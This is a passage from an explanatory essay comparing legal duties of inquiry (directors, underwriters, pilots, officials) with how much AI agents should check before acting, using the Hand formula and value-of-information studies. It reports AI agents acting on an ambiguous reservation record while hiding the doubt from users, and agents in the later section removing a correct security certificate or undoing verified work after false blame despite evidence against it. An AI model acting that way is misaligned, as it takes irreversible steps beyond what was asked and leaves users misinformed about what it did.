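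An American court went much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen her eye doctors for years about irritation that they blamed on her contact lenses. They first measured the pressure in her eyes when she was 32, and by then glaucoma had permanently destroyed much of her sight. Experts for both sides agreed that doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 has the disease. The Washington Supreme Court, citing Hand's opinion, held the doctors negligent anyway, as a matter of law, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

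*Helling* applies the reasoning about radios to a harder case. If a test costs $10 and finds one ill person in every 25,000, finding each one costs $250,000. If the test wrongly flags even 2% of healthy patients, about 500 people will need further examinations for each one who is ill. Testing might still be worthwhile to save someone's sight, but the court did not weigh the benefits against these burdens, and the profession's custom may have been based on such a calculation. In 1975 Washington's legislature tried to restore the professional standard, though the state's courts continued to allow some claims like Helling's. Most American courts have not followed *Helling*.

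### Pilots and "all available information"

The US rule for pilots has the broadest wording. eCFR's *§ 91.103 Preflight action* requires a pilot in command to become familiar with "all available information concerning that flight" before it begins. For every flight, this includes runway lengths at the airports the pilot plans to use and the aircraft's takeoff and landing distances. A pilot who will fly on instruments or leave the vicinity of an airport must also know the weather reports and forecasts, fuel requirements, alternatives if the flight cannot be completed, and any delays reported by air traffic control.

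No pilot can learn everything available before a flight. *Preflight activity*, a legal column by the pilots' association AOPA, explains that the rule's language is intentionally general because preparation varies so much between pilots, aircraft and conditions. The drawback is that an investigator can nearly always find something the pilot missed. Flying's *What is All information?* describes a hypothetical pilot facing an investigator who has a printout showing a closed runway or a thunderstorm that was public knowledge at least five minutes before takeoff. Relying on one official source does not protect the pilot either. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rule, warns in a *General Disclaimer* (2013) that pilots should not treat its own flight-planning site as their only source.

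The fixed list is less open to hindsight, because a pilot either looked up the runway length or didn't. The FAA can also suspend a pilot's certificate after a flight that landed safely, whereas a negligence claim requires a loss. This strictness is justified because most of the information is free and takes minutes to obtain, passengers can't check it themselves, and a pilot who discovers a fuel shortage over the sea can't stop to think.

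### Officials and the obvious inquiry

English law on how much officials must find out before making a decision goes back to a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The Labour council had planned to replace its five grammar schools, which selected pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools open to all. The Conservatives won the local election in May 1976 and tried to keep the grammar schools, only months before the new school year. According to Tameside Correspondent's *The 1976 Tameside power shift that changed UK public law forever* (2026), the education secretary called such a late reversal unreasonable and sought a court order to enforce the original plan.

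The Education Secretary lost in the House of Lords in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976). He could intervene only if Tameside council was acting unreasonably, and he had too little evidence that it could not select pupils in the time left. Lord Diplock wrote that the minister had to ask the right question and then take "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". Lawyers now call this the *Tameside* duty.

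Judges have since read the duty narrowly. The main modern authority is a 2014 case about the reburial of King Richard III, in which campaigners argued unsuccessfully that the justice secretary should have consulted the public before allowing it in Leicester. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* summarizes the principles that courts now apply. The public body chooses what inquiries to make and how intensive they should be. A judge who thinks further inquiry would have been sensible must still uphold the decision, unless no reasonable authority could have believed that it knew enough. In a planning case reported by Estates Gazette, the judge held that officials could decide without a structural survey and described the test as "one of rationality, not of process". The Delaware court in *Brehm* described its own test in almost the opposite way.

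Australian courts start from a narrower duty. In *Prasad v. Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs* (1985), Justice Wilcox suggested that an official acts unreasonably by deciding without trying to get information that is obviously available and centrally relevant. He called the suggestion tentative, and the case did not depend on it. Australia's highest court, the High Court, considered it in *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v SZIAI* (2009) and accepted only that an official might, in some circumstances, go wrong by skipping an "obvious inquiry about a critical fact" when that fact is easy to establish.

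The case concerned a Bangladeshi man who sought protection in Australia, saying he had converted to the Ahmadi branch of Islam and received death threats. He gave a tribunal two certificates from Ahmadis in his home city, each with a telephone number. The head of the Ahmadi community in Bangladesh then wrote that the certificates were forgeries. The man's lawyers replied that he disputed this but had no other proof, and the tribunal rejected his claim without calling either number.

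The High Court held that the calls would have been useless, because an admission of forgery would only have strengthened the case against the applicant, and vouching for him would have added nothing to the certificates. This reasoning is slightly incomplete, since a caller could have asked for details and compared them with the applicant's own account. Justice Heydon had a better argument, that the applicant could have contacted the men himself and had never asked the tribunal to do so. On either argument, the question was whether the missing information would have made a difference, as it was for the tugs, whose masters would have acted on the missing forecast.

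The decision left the Australian duty unclear. Smyth (2010) found in *Inquisitorial Adjudication* that lower courts were uncertain about the duty's status a year later.

### Which role does an AI agent resemble?

| Role | Required inquiry | Strictness of review | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director (Delaware) | Material information reasonably available | Low: gross negligence | Shareholders want directors to take risks |
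| Lawyer (Rule 11) | Reasonable in the circumstances | Medium: objective, but allows for time and sources | Courts and opponents rely on what lawyers file |
| Underwriter | Reasonable investigation, including checks on management's answers | High: the underwriter must prove it | Management has a reason to mislead, and investors cannot check |
| Tug owner | Cheap, reliable means of learning about danger | Medium to high: custom is no complete defense | The forecast cost little and could save the tow |
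| Doctor (England) | What a responsible body of doctors would do | Low to medium: the opinion needs a logical basis | Judges lack medical expertise, and tests can do harm |
| Pilot (US) | All available information, including a fixed list | High: no loss necessary | Errors can kill, and the facts are easy to get |
| Official (England) | Reasonable steps to get relevant information | Low: only if no reasonable authority would have stopped there | Public bodies set their own priorities |
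| Official (Australia) | Perhaps an obvious inquiry into a critical, easily ascertained fact | Low | Applicants must make their own case |

An AI agent that decides refunds most resembles a public official, because it applies set conditions to a customer's claim. Whether the retailer has already refunded the charge is a critical fact that the agent can check with one query to the retailer's own records, so an agent that never checks would fail even the Australian test. But a retailer should require more than that test does. Judges are lenient with officials partly because staff time is scarce and elected governments decide how to spend it, and neither reason applies to an automatic lookup. The customer may also have a motive to distort the facts, as BarChris's treasurer did, so the agent should check the customer's account against the records where it can.

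When a company buys goods, choosing between two suitable suppliers is a business judgment, and the company has little reason to second-guess a sensible choice that turns out badly. Finding out what the company needs and whether the product matches is less a matter of judgment. A seller's description of its own goods is the kind of statement an underwriter would have to verify. In the parts order that cost the manufacturer $8,000, the agent needed the current specification. If the manufacturer kept it where the agent could read it, checking was at least as easy as tuning in to a weather forecast. If the manufacturer gave the agent no access, it resembles the tugs' owner, who did not supply working radios.

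*Bolam* is a poor fit for an agent that diagnoses patients, even though a doctor is the obvious comparison. Agreement among doctors carries weight because they trained in different places and have seen different patients. If ten hospitals use agents built on the same model, their agreement is closer to one opinion repeated ten times. Judges would therefore have more reason to examine the logic of the opinion, as *Bolitho* allows. They should be wary of *Helling*, though, because software could easily recommend a cheap test to every patient, and the patients would suffer the consequences of false alarms.

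Of these professions, flying is the closest comparison to deploying code. A bad release can reach every user at once, users cannot inspect it first, and the agent can retrieve most of the relevant facts in seconds. A company could copy the structure of the pilot rule by giving the agent a general duty to inform itself and a short list of things it must always check, such as the test results for the exact version, the age of the latest backup and the steps for undoing the release. The comparison is weaker when a team can release a change to 1% of users and withdraw it within minutes, because a pilot cannot do the same with a takeoff. It is strongest for actions like the deletion at PocketOS, where the agent needed to know beforehand what the storage held and whether another copy existed.

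## How much should an agent find out before it acts?

A manufacturer can't tell from a phrase such as "reasonably available" whether its purchasing agent should spend $260 checking a specification. Judge Learned Hand, who ruled on the tugs without working radios, suggested a way to reason about such questions fifteen years later, in another shipping case.

### The Hand formula

*United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Second Circuit, 1947) concerned the barge *Anna C*, which sank in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines carelessly, and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in its hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so the barge's owner had no way of finding out about the leak.

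Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who skips a precaution is liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*

A storm or a busy harbor raises *P*. *B* includes the bargee's confinement as well as his wages, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Hand held only that somebody should have been aboard during working hours, and the barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

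### What an inquiry is worth

Learning that a specification has changed saves money only if the agent then orders different parts. Decision theorists call the expected gain from being able to decide differently the value of information, a concept that Ronald Howard set out in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to an agent that is considering whether to put question *q* to a user:

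net value of *q* = Σ p(*y*) × *V*(*y*) − *V*(now) − *c*

Here *V*(now) is the expected result of the best action the agent could take without asking. *V*(*y*) is the expected result of the best action after answer *y*, p(*y*) is the chance of that answer, and *c* measures the time and effort the question takes from the user. The agent asks the question when the net value is positive, and otherwise acts without asking.

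Finding something out doesn't improve a decision unless it could change the agent's choice, even if it removes a lot of doubt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, show that an agent that overlooks this will never check anything. Suppose an agent is considering an order and scores each check by how much it expects the check to lower that order's risk. Before the check, the possible good and bad news balance out, so the order's expected risk stays the same and checking appears to use resources without any benefit. Checking helps because the agent can decide not to place the order if the news is bad.

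In the manufacturer's case, the agent held a specification that was nine days old. Assume a 10% chance that it had changed, a loss of $8,000 if the agent ordered from an outdated version, and an engineer whose answer would reveal 90% of changes. Asking the engineer costs $260 in staff time and delay. The expected saving is

0.10 × 0.90 × $8,000 = $720

so the agent should ask. Asking stops being worthwhile when the chance of a change falls below $260 ÷ (0.90 × $8,000), or about 3.6%. An agent facing a 2% chance would be right to order without asking, even on the rare occasion when the specification had in fact changed. (The 10% is only an assumption, since some specifications go out of date much faster than others.)

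The calculation also assumes that the engineer never reports a change that hasn't happened, and that catching a change in time avoids the whole loss. Neither assumption is essential here. If the engineer wrongly reported a change for 5% of unchanged specifications, and each false alarm cost $1,000, the expected saving would fall by $45. If catching a change avoided only half the loss, the expected saving would fall to $360. With both problems, it would be $315, still more than $260.

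### How the stakes alter the answer

| Change to the example | Expected saving from asking | Cost of asking | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $720 | $260 | Yes |
| The company can cancel a wrong order for $500 | $45 | $260 | No |
| Wrong parts would also cost a customer $20,000 | $2,520 | $260 | Yes |
| Waiting for the answer forfeits a $1,500 discount | $720 | $1,760 | No |

A right to cancel limits the harm from a mistake only if someone notices the mistake in time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates the value of a question by simulating the user's possible answers. When users could easily correct it afterwards, the assistant calculated that asking first often had no benefit, but those users could see what it had done. Zhao and colleagues gave 13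 agents a tool for undoing their actions, and agents that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted despite a sign of a second matching record, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in no more than half of those runs. A user who doesn't know that a second reservation exists has no reason to ask the agent to restore the first.

An agent may need to treat irreversible actions differently, as well as assign them a larger loss. *CASEL* (2026), a method for controlling how agents carry out each step, sorts actions into reads, reversible actions, compensable actions and irreversible ones. The category determines which options the agent has. The agent can always check, ask or decline, but it can't substitute a trial run for an irreversible action. One reason for caution is that an early irreversible step in a long task can restrict every later correction (*Designing for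 Doubt*, 2026). The eventual loss can then be much larger than the loss from that step alone.

Losses to other people count too. Hand's *L* covered injuries to other vessels, and if an agent cancels a stranger's flight, the stranger bears most of the harm. An agent that considers only its principal's losses will check too little unless liability rules make the principal pay for the rest.

A deadline makes waiting riskier, but the agent seldom has to choose between acting in full and waiting. It might order a quarter of the parts now, or find a quicker way to check. A deadline also justifies acting on less information only if it is real. Trans Union's directors still had time to ask about the price when they approved the sale.

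If the possible loss is large enough, even a reassuring answer won't justify going ahead. Wang and colleagues describe an agent with a shipping address it stored 60 days ago. It should send printed documents there without checking, but confirm the address before sending something valuable. They show that as the stakes rise, the best choice can move from proceeding, to checking, to declining without a check, because a fallible check can't remove enough doubt. In the parts example, even after the engineer reported no change, there would still be a 1.1% chance of one. That risk is tolerable when $8,000 is at stake. If the wrong part could cause a $5 million accident, the remaining expected loss would be about $55,000, and the agent should probably leave the order to someone who can verify the specification more reliably.

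### What cheap lookups change

Most of the $260 in the example pays for involving a person. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent look a fact up when a read-only call can settle it, and ask the user when none can. Suppose the agent can query the company's specification database for two cents, and the database is as reliable as the engineer. The query is worth making unless the chance of a change is below about 1 in 360,000. If it finds no change, also asking the engineer would save only about $79 on average, assuming the two sources err independently. The lookup lets the company reasonably expect more of its agent and spares the engineer a question.

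A company whose agent skips such a lookup would have a weak defense. An extract on vLex from an American railroad case, *Graf v. Elgin, Joliet and Eastern Railway*, calls neglect of a duty gross negligence if the burden of performing it is "much less than the expected benefits". Courts that equate gross negligence with recklessness would require more. In a 1966 appeal over a fire in Sydney Harbour, the Privy Council similarly held that, under ordinary negligence, a reasonable person guards against even a small risk of serious damage when there is no good reason not to.

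This doesn't mean an agent should check everything. Wang and colleagues tested a program that examines each proposed action and chooses which checks to run based on their value. Checking everything cost 62% more and let some harmful actions through, presumably because some facts had no reliable check. The selective program let no harmful actions through, but it allowed only 44% of the proposed actions to go ahead.

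### Three kinds of epistemic action

Any such calculation can rank only the inquiries the agent is able to make. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) borrow the term "epistemic action" from cognitive science for an action that improves the evidence for a later choice. For example, someone solving a Rubik's Cube may turn the whole cube around to see a hidden face, which leaves the puzzle unchanged. Twisting one layer changes the puzzle, so it is a pragmatic action.

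Liu and colleagues distinguish three modes of epistemic action:

- **Acquiring** supplies a missing fact. The purchasing agent might read the current specification or ask the engineer.
- **Transforming** puts existing evidence into a more useful form. The agent might line up the old and new versions of a 60-page specification to find the one measurement that differs.
- **Probing** creates evidence that doesn't exist yet. The agent might order a single part and ask the workshop to fit it before ordering the rest.

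A probe can have side effects. The sample order costs money, so the agent needs authorization to place it. Questioning another agent can change how that agent behaves, which makes its answers harder to interpret.

The paper argues for better design and reports no experiment. Its most useful point is that an agent can't choose an inquiry its tools don't allow, even if it estimates the value of that inquiry perfectly. For example, an agent that can only search and retrieve can't order a sample. Whoever chooses the tools therefore partly decides what information is reasonably available.

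### When to ask a person, and how often

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer depends on when an agent receives it. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. The missing piece might be the goal, such as what the user wanted the agent to produce, or an input, such as which data to use. The table shows how often agents solved a task at least once in three attempts.

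| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

The paper's explanation is that an answer can help only with work that doesn't yet depend on a wrong guess. A mistaken goal affects nearly every step, so on the short tasks most of the benefit of correcting it was gone by the 30% mark. The paper's summary states that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but the code repair results contradict this. The samples are small, with 18 to 28 combinations of task and model in each row, and the models are about a year old. When the models could choose whether and when to ask, only two asked,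 on average 43% and 50% of the way through.

An agent often can't tell what is missing until it has looked around, so asking everything at the start isn't the solution. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid several gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% with just the written instructions. A sensible compromise is for the agent to read first, then ask, and only then change anything. This keeps it from committing to a guess, though a six-step task leaves little room for reading.

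An agent that asks too many questions wastes the time the user hoped to save. Trinh and colleagues score agents on the share of gaps they resolve and the share of their questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on the number of questions an agent could ask in customer service and shopping tasks with simulated users. Each question counted as one unit of burden on the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was unnecessary. Limits of one to three questions reduced this burden by 36% to 73%, while agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. But agents earned much of that score without asking anything, and the limits preserved only 49% to 80% of the improvement that came from asking.

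Which questions an agent asks matters more than how many. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Annotators comparing conversations with equal numbers of questions found unnecessary questions tiring, but the length of the questions made little difference. In the shopping tasks, however, even agents with no limit obtained only 31% of the requirements that the shopper hadn't volunteered.

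More reasoning doesn't reliably lead agents to find out more before they act. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked users for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. Zhao and colleagues found that one model, gpt-oss-120b, opened a second matching record over 90% of the time at high effort but under 10% of the time at low effort. Perhaps extra reasoning encourages agents to look things up but also makes them more confident about what the user meant, though two different experiments can't establish this.

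### Objections to the calculation

Nobody told the purchasing agent that the chance of a change was 10%, and a model's own estimate may be poor. Dong and colleagues found that models judged probabilities reasonably well when guessing animals but less well when diagnosing diseases. In one set of tests, their method beat the best alternative at the three lowest penalties per question but did worse at the two highest. At the highest penalty, it would have done better by asking nothing. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method for customer service, where it slightly increased the burden on users and lowered the task score.

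The best reply is that the agent usually needs to know only whether the probability is above or below 3.6%, not its exact value. The manufacturer can help by counting past cases. If specifications had changed unnoticed before 30 of the last 400 comparable orders, the rate would be 7.5%, and the company could tell the agent to ask. When a lookup costs two cents, almost any plausible estimate leads to the same decision. For rare or new kinds of action, there may be no records to count, in which case a cautious fixed rule is better than an invented probability.

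An accurate average can mislead because it leaves out how much is at risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two coin tosses. One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but few people would be indifferent between them. Most people are averse to risk, and some especially dislike bets whose odds they don't know. A company that couldn't survive an $8,000 loss might sensibly pay more than $720 for the inquiry, so the agent's instructions should include the principal's attitude to risk.

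A harder problem is that an agent can't estimate the value of learning a fact it hasn't thought of. Zhao and colleagues gave agents a search tool that returned only the first of two matching reservations, with no sign that another existed. The newest Claude and GPT models acted on that result in 93% to 100% of runs. The tool's description gave them no reason to expect a second match, so this was hardly careless. When a note warned that other reservations might match, they acted in only 3% to 14% of runs.

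People who know the work can supply such warnings in advance. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested personal assistants built on two small open models, on tasks such as canceling subscriptions. Giving them a list of six specific checks raised their scores by 9 and 5 points. Telling them to ask when unsure raised their scores by 3 and 4 points, small enough to be chance. We would expect this if the agents didn't know what they were missing. A list of the facts required for each action, like the one Lin and colleagues propose, serves the same purpose, and the company can add to it after each failure. No list will cover facts that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but negligence law doesn't require anyone to foresee them.

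Lawyers may also object that courts don't do this arithmetic. Hand put no numbers into his own formula. He reviewed more than a dozen earlier decisions, found no general rule about absent bargees, and said only that algebra might "possibly" make the idea clearer. Some losses can't be priced at all. *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc* (2020), a book chapter about a 1987 case, describes how Judge Richard Posner used the formula in refusing to hold a hotel liable after an intruder came through an unlocked door and assaulted a guest. In an alternative dissent included in the chapter, Hannah Brenner Johnson objects that courts often undervalue such a loss when they try to quantify it.

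These are good reasons not to treat the result as a prediction of what a court will decide. But a manufacturer, unlike a judge looking back at one accident, has to choose a rule for thousands of future orders, and any rule implies some view of which checks are worth their cost. Working out the figures openly at least lets others challenge them. It also carries some legal risk. In experiments published in 2000, W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against people's lives. That risk is slight for a parts order and much greater for an agent whose mistakes could injure someone.

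## When may a decision-maker rely on information from someone else?

When the purchasing agent asks an engineer whether a specification has changed, it has to decide whether to believe the answer. Nobody could run a company, or complete an order, if they had to verify everything other people told them. The law in Delaware, Germany and Australia therefore lets decision-makers rely on others, under much the same conditions in each place.

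### Reliance on officers and experts in Delaware

Subsection (e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors may also rely on "any other person", such as an investment bank, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and if the company selected the person with reasonable care.

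Trans Union's directors argued in *Van Gorkom* that they had relied on reports from company officers, and they lost. Van Gorkom, the chief executive, hadn't read the merger agreement he described to them. The study by Romans, the chief financial officer, examined whether a buyout could be financed, not what the company was worth. The court held that a report must be pertinent to the decision, and that directors may rely on it in good faith but not blindly.

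Disney's directors did better because they had consulted Crystal, the pay expert. In *Brehm*, the Delaware Supreme Court said shareholders could defeat this defense by showing that the directors didn't actually rely on the expert, relied on him in bad faith, couldn't reasonably have thought the subject was within his competence, or were to blame for choosing him carelessly. Shareholders could also show that the missing fact was so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said, or that the decision amounted to waste or fraud. They had to set out specific facts in their complaint, which is hard for people who weren't present when the directors made the decision.

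Directors can also lose this protection if they have a personal interest in the outcome. Delaware's Court of Chancery has limited it to disinterested directors accused of carelessness. Uebler (2010), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argues that directors with a conflict of interest should also have it if they relied on an expert reasonably and in good faith.

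### The ISION decision and the plausibility check

Germany has no statute on this point, so its courts developed the rules. *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024) describes the leading case, which the Federal Court of Justice decided in 2011. The executives of ISION, an internet company, had increased its capital by a method that turned out to be illegal. A partner in the law firm working on the transaction had suggested the method. He was also a member of ISION's supervisory board, which oversees the executives. The executives said they had trusted him and his firm.

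The court held that executives bear the risk of getting the law wrong even if they are not lawyers. They can escape liability by relying on advice only if they gave the adviser a full account of the situation and all the necessary documents, the adviser was independent and qualified to answer the question, and they checked that the advice was plausible.

In 2015 the same court explained that, for the plausibility check, executives need only ask whether the adviser had the necessary information and used it, and whether the advice consistently answers the questions that would occur to someone without legal training. An executive who doesn't know company law can still do this, for example by noticing that a lawyer's letter doesn't mention the contract it is supposed to be about.

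The duty of full disclosure makes the person who asked for advice partly responsible if that advice is bad. Delaware's statute doesn't mention such a duty, but directors who withheld an important fact from an expert would struggle to show that they relied on the expert's advice in good faith.

### Red flags at WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telephone company, sold nearly $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001. It was hiding enormous expenses, partly by recording as investments the fees it paid to use other companies' lines. When it collapsed, investors sued the underwriters. The underwriters argued that the law allowed them to rely on WorldCom's annual accounts because Arthur Andersen, a major accounting firm, had audited them.

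In 2004 Judge Denise Cote, of the federal court in New York, agreed that underwriters can generally trust audited accounts unless they encounter a red flag, a sign that should make a reasonable decision-maker doubt the information. WorldCom had reported line costs of about 43% of its revenue, compared with about 47% at AT&T and 53% at Sprint. Cote refused to dismiss the claims because a jury could find this advantage surprising enough to require questions. She also held that Andersen's letters about WorldCom's unaudited quarterly figures were not expert opinions, so the underwriters had to investigate those figures themselves. The banks settled for a total of about $6 billion before any jury decided whether the low costs were a red flag.

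Investors' lawyers found this red flag after they knew about the fraud. Companies often have lower costs than their competitors, usually because they are better run or count costs differently, so a gap of four percentage points is weak evidence of falsified accounts. But the gap was a good reason to ask WorldCom how it had achieved such low costs, and asking would have taken little effort.

Australian law has a similar rule for directors. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, quotes a recent judgment under which directors may rely on managers without verification unless they know, or with ordinary care should know, of facts that make this unreasonable.

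### A short test

These rules reduce to four questions:

1. Is the source competent on this subject, and free of a strong reason to mislead?
2. Did it answer the question that the decision depends on, with the relevant facts in front of it?
3. Did the decision-maker actually receive the answer and use it before deciding?
4. Did the decision-maker follow up any warning that the answer might be wrong?

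A source can be sound in some respects and not in others. BarChris's treasurer knew what the underwriters were asking about, but he had a reason to mislead them, and the missing minutes were a warning. The third question excludes reports that a board commissions only to have them on file.

### May directors rely on AI output?

Delaware requires each director to be a "natural person", meaning a human. It allows directors to rely on any "person", which also covers companies such as banks. Software is not a person in either sense. Langenbucher reads the statute as assuming that human advisers present their findings to the board.

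A director could argue that an AI system's output is one of the company's records, on which the statute also permits reliance. This argument is plausible if the system retrieved last month's inventory from the company's books, but much less plausible if it predicted next year's sales. Directors have a stronger case for relying on a report that an employee used AI to prepare, because the employee is then the source. Bell notes that Australian directors may then need reason to believe that the employee is competent at using AI responsibly. He suggests that boards require managers to say whether they used AI in a report, how they verified its output, and whether they consider it reliable.

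Bell doubts that Australian law protects directors who rely directly on AI. Section 189 of the Corporations Act presumes that reliance was reasonable if the information came from a suitable employee, adviser or fellow director and the director assessed it independently. Bell points out that the adviser must be a person, and asks how a director could assess advice whose data and reasoning may be unknowable. He also thinks it "extremely doubtful" that the business judgment rule would cover a director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation, because the rule requires a conscious decision and the director's own rational belief that the decision serves the company.

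*AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) argues that as AI tools become cheaper and more accurate, courts may no longer consider directors who decide without them reasonably informed. This "AI judgment rule", as the paper calls it, is a prediction about where the law is heading. The paper adds that boards may still weigh the cost of information against its benefits, and that AI predictions are of little use where there is no relevant past data, as in an unprecedented geopolitical crisis. Bell accepts that directors may increasingly benefit from consulting AI, but thinks it too prescriptive to expect them to search everything available online.

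A director can follow both pieces of advice by consulting the system and then thinking about its answer, but this may be hard in practice. Helleringer and Möslein cite experiments in which people tended to accept AI advice entirely, especially on questions involving many numbers.

Langenbucher explains why thinking about the answer may not be enough. She imagines a board that asks an AI system how the market will value the company's shares when it first sells them to the public. A human expert could explain the forecast and discuss whether the company is an unusual case. A black-box system, whose workings nobody can inspect, might have based its forecast on the chief executive's looks or the number of coffee shops near the stock exchange. Even a system that lists its variables doesn't give a causal explanation, and the mistake may lie somewhere other than in those variables. She concludes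 that AI is neither an ordinary tool nor an expert, and that the extra legal duties of boards that consult experts don't fit it well. In her view, directors' duties should depend on how far the decision is a business judgment and how much of it the board has handed to the AI system. A board that gets an idea for a new antibiotic from a prediction still makes its own decision, but this is less clear when a board has misgivings about a new director an AI system suggests and appoints that person anyway.

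Her objection is strongest for predictions that nobody can test. If an AI system states that a contract expires in March and cites the clause, a director can read the clause. If the system makes a forecast and has made 500 similar ones before, the company can count how many were right, as it would to check a measuring instrument. Neither check works for a recommendation about who should join the board.

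### Applying the test to an agent's sources

An agent gets most of its information from tools, from users and increasingly from other agents. The purchasing agent might have these sources:

| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification database | Which version the engineers approved | Whether the workshop still needs the part | Two current records for one part |
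| Employee who requests the part | What the employee wants | Whether the supplier has changed the product | The request conflicts with the database |
| Supplier's sales agent | Price and stock | Whether the part suits the manufacturer's machine | The answer changes when the agent asks again |

The supplier's agent also does poorly on the first question when it describes the part's quality, because it has a motive to make a sale.

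### Tools that answer a different question

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether Bitcoin's price would be higher in 30 days. Each model played an analyst's assistant and could give a probability, search the web or decline. The models gave a probability 24.5% of the time when they saw a few basic market figures, and 37.6% of the time when they saw a fuller panel of technical indicators. When Aggarwal replaced every number on the fuller panel with figures for the same asset from a different date, the models still gave a probability 36.8% of the time.

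Three Claude models account for most of the increase. They answered 1.4% of the time with the basic figures and 40.3% with either panel. Three other models nearly always answered, and four never did, although one of the four mostly produced output that Aggarwal's software couldn't read.

It would be unfair to blame the models for believing the invented numbers, because nothing on the panel revealed the substitution. But they failed the second question of the test, whether the source had answered the question that mattered, because they overlooked that even the genuine panel couldn't answer it. They did understand the panels. When Aggarwal asked about something a panel showed, such as whether an indicator was above a certain level, they were right 99.9% of the time.

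In a related experiment with 40 cases, the models answered 54% of the time when shown a full panel. Telling them to first judge whether the question was answerable reduced this to 10%, and telling them to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 48%. A similar instruction could help a purchasing agent, since a detailed data sheet doesn't show that the workshop needs the part.

The results look less alarming given how Aggarwal defined a commitment. He counted a model as committed even if it put the chance of a price rise at 52%. If he had counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the 54% figure would have been 7.5%. Most of the models were therefore giving cautious forecasts, not bold ones, when they should have declined.

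### Users who wrongly blame the agent

An agent may also face a user who is confident but mistaken. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave agents 365 tasks in which their work was correct but a message then blamed it for a later problem. The agents could see why the work had been done that way, but they couldn't access the systems containing the facts that would disprove the accusation. The right response was to leave the work unchanged and ask for the missing evidence.

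In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that the certificate had no replacement and that removing it would disable the site's secure connection, but removed it anyway. Three other models given the same evidence kept the certificate and asked for the provider to check.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Weaker models usually accepted the blame and acted on it, while stronger ones often acted against evidence they had already found. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited evidence that the work was correct. Those runs fail on the fourth question because the agent noticed the warning and proceeded anyway.

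A user can be a reliable source on one part of a complaint and not another. The manager knows that the website shows an error, but not necessarily what caused it, so an agent should take the error seriously and treat the manager's explanation as a guess. The manager's messages also never specified a remedy, so the agent made its own choice to remove the certificate, which caused the damage.

Mao and colleagues also told two of the models not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check in their workspace. The share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. Software that blocked irreversible steps when an agent seemed to be giving in reduced it to 10.8%. But every accusation in the experiment was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have scored perfectly. The rule might also stop an agent from correcting a real mistake if the proof was outside its workspace.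 In ordinary use, where many complaints are justified, the agent would need a quick way to get that proof from someone who has it.

### Other agents with good and bad records

People check a colleague's work less after it has been right many times. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. Four agents had to escape from a room by combining the answers to four arithmetic puzzles into a password. Each could see only its own puzzle, but could pay a coin to see another agent's and solve it independently. The game eliminated any agent that submitted a wrong password, and eliminated one at random if nobody submitted a password. Three of the agents used the model Chen was testing, and a script controlled the fourth.

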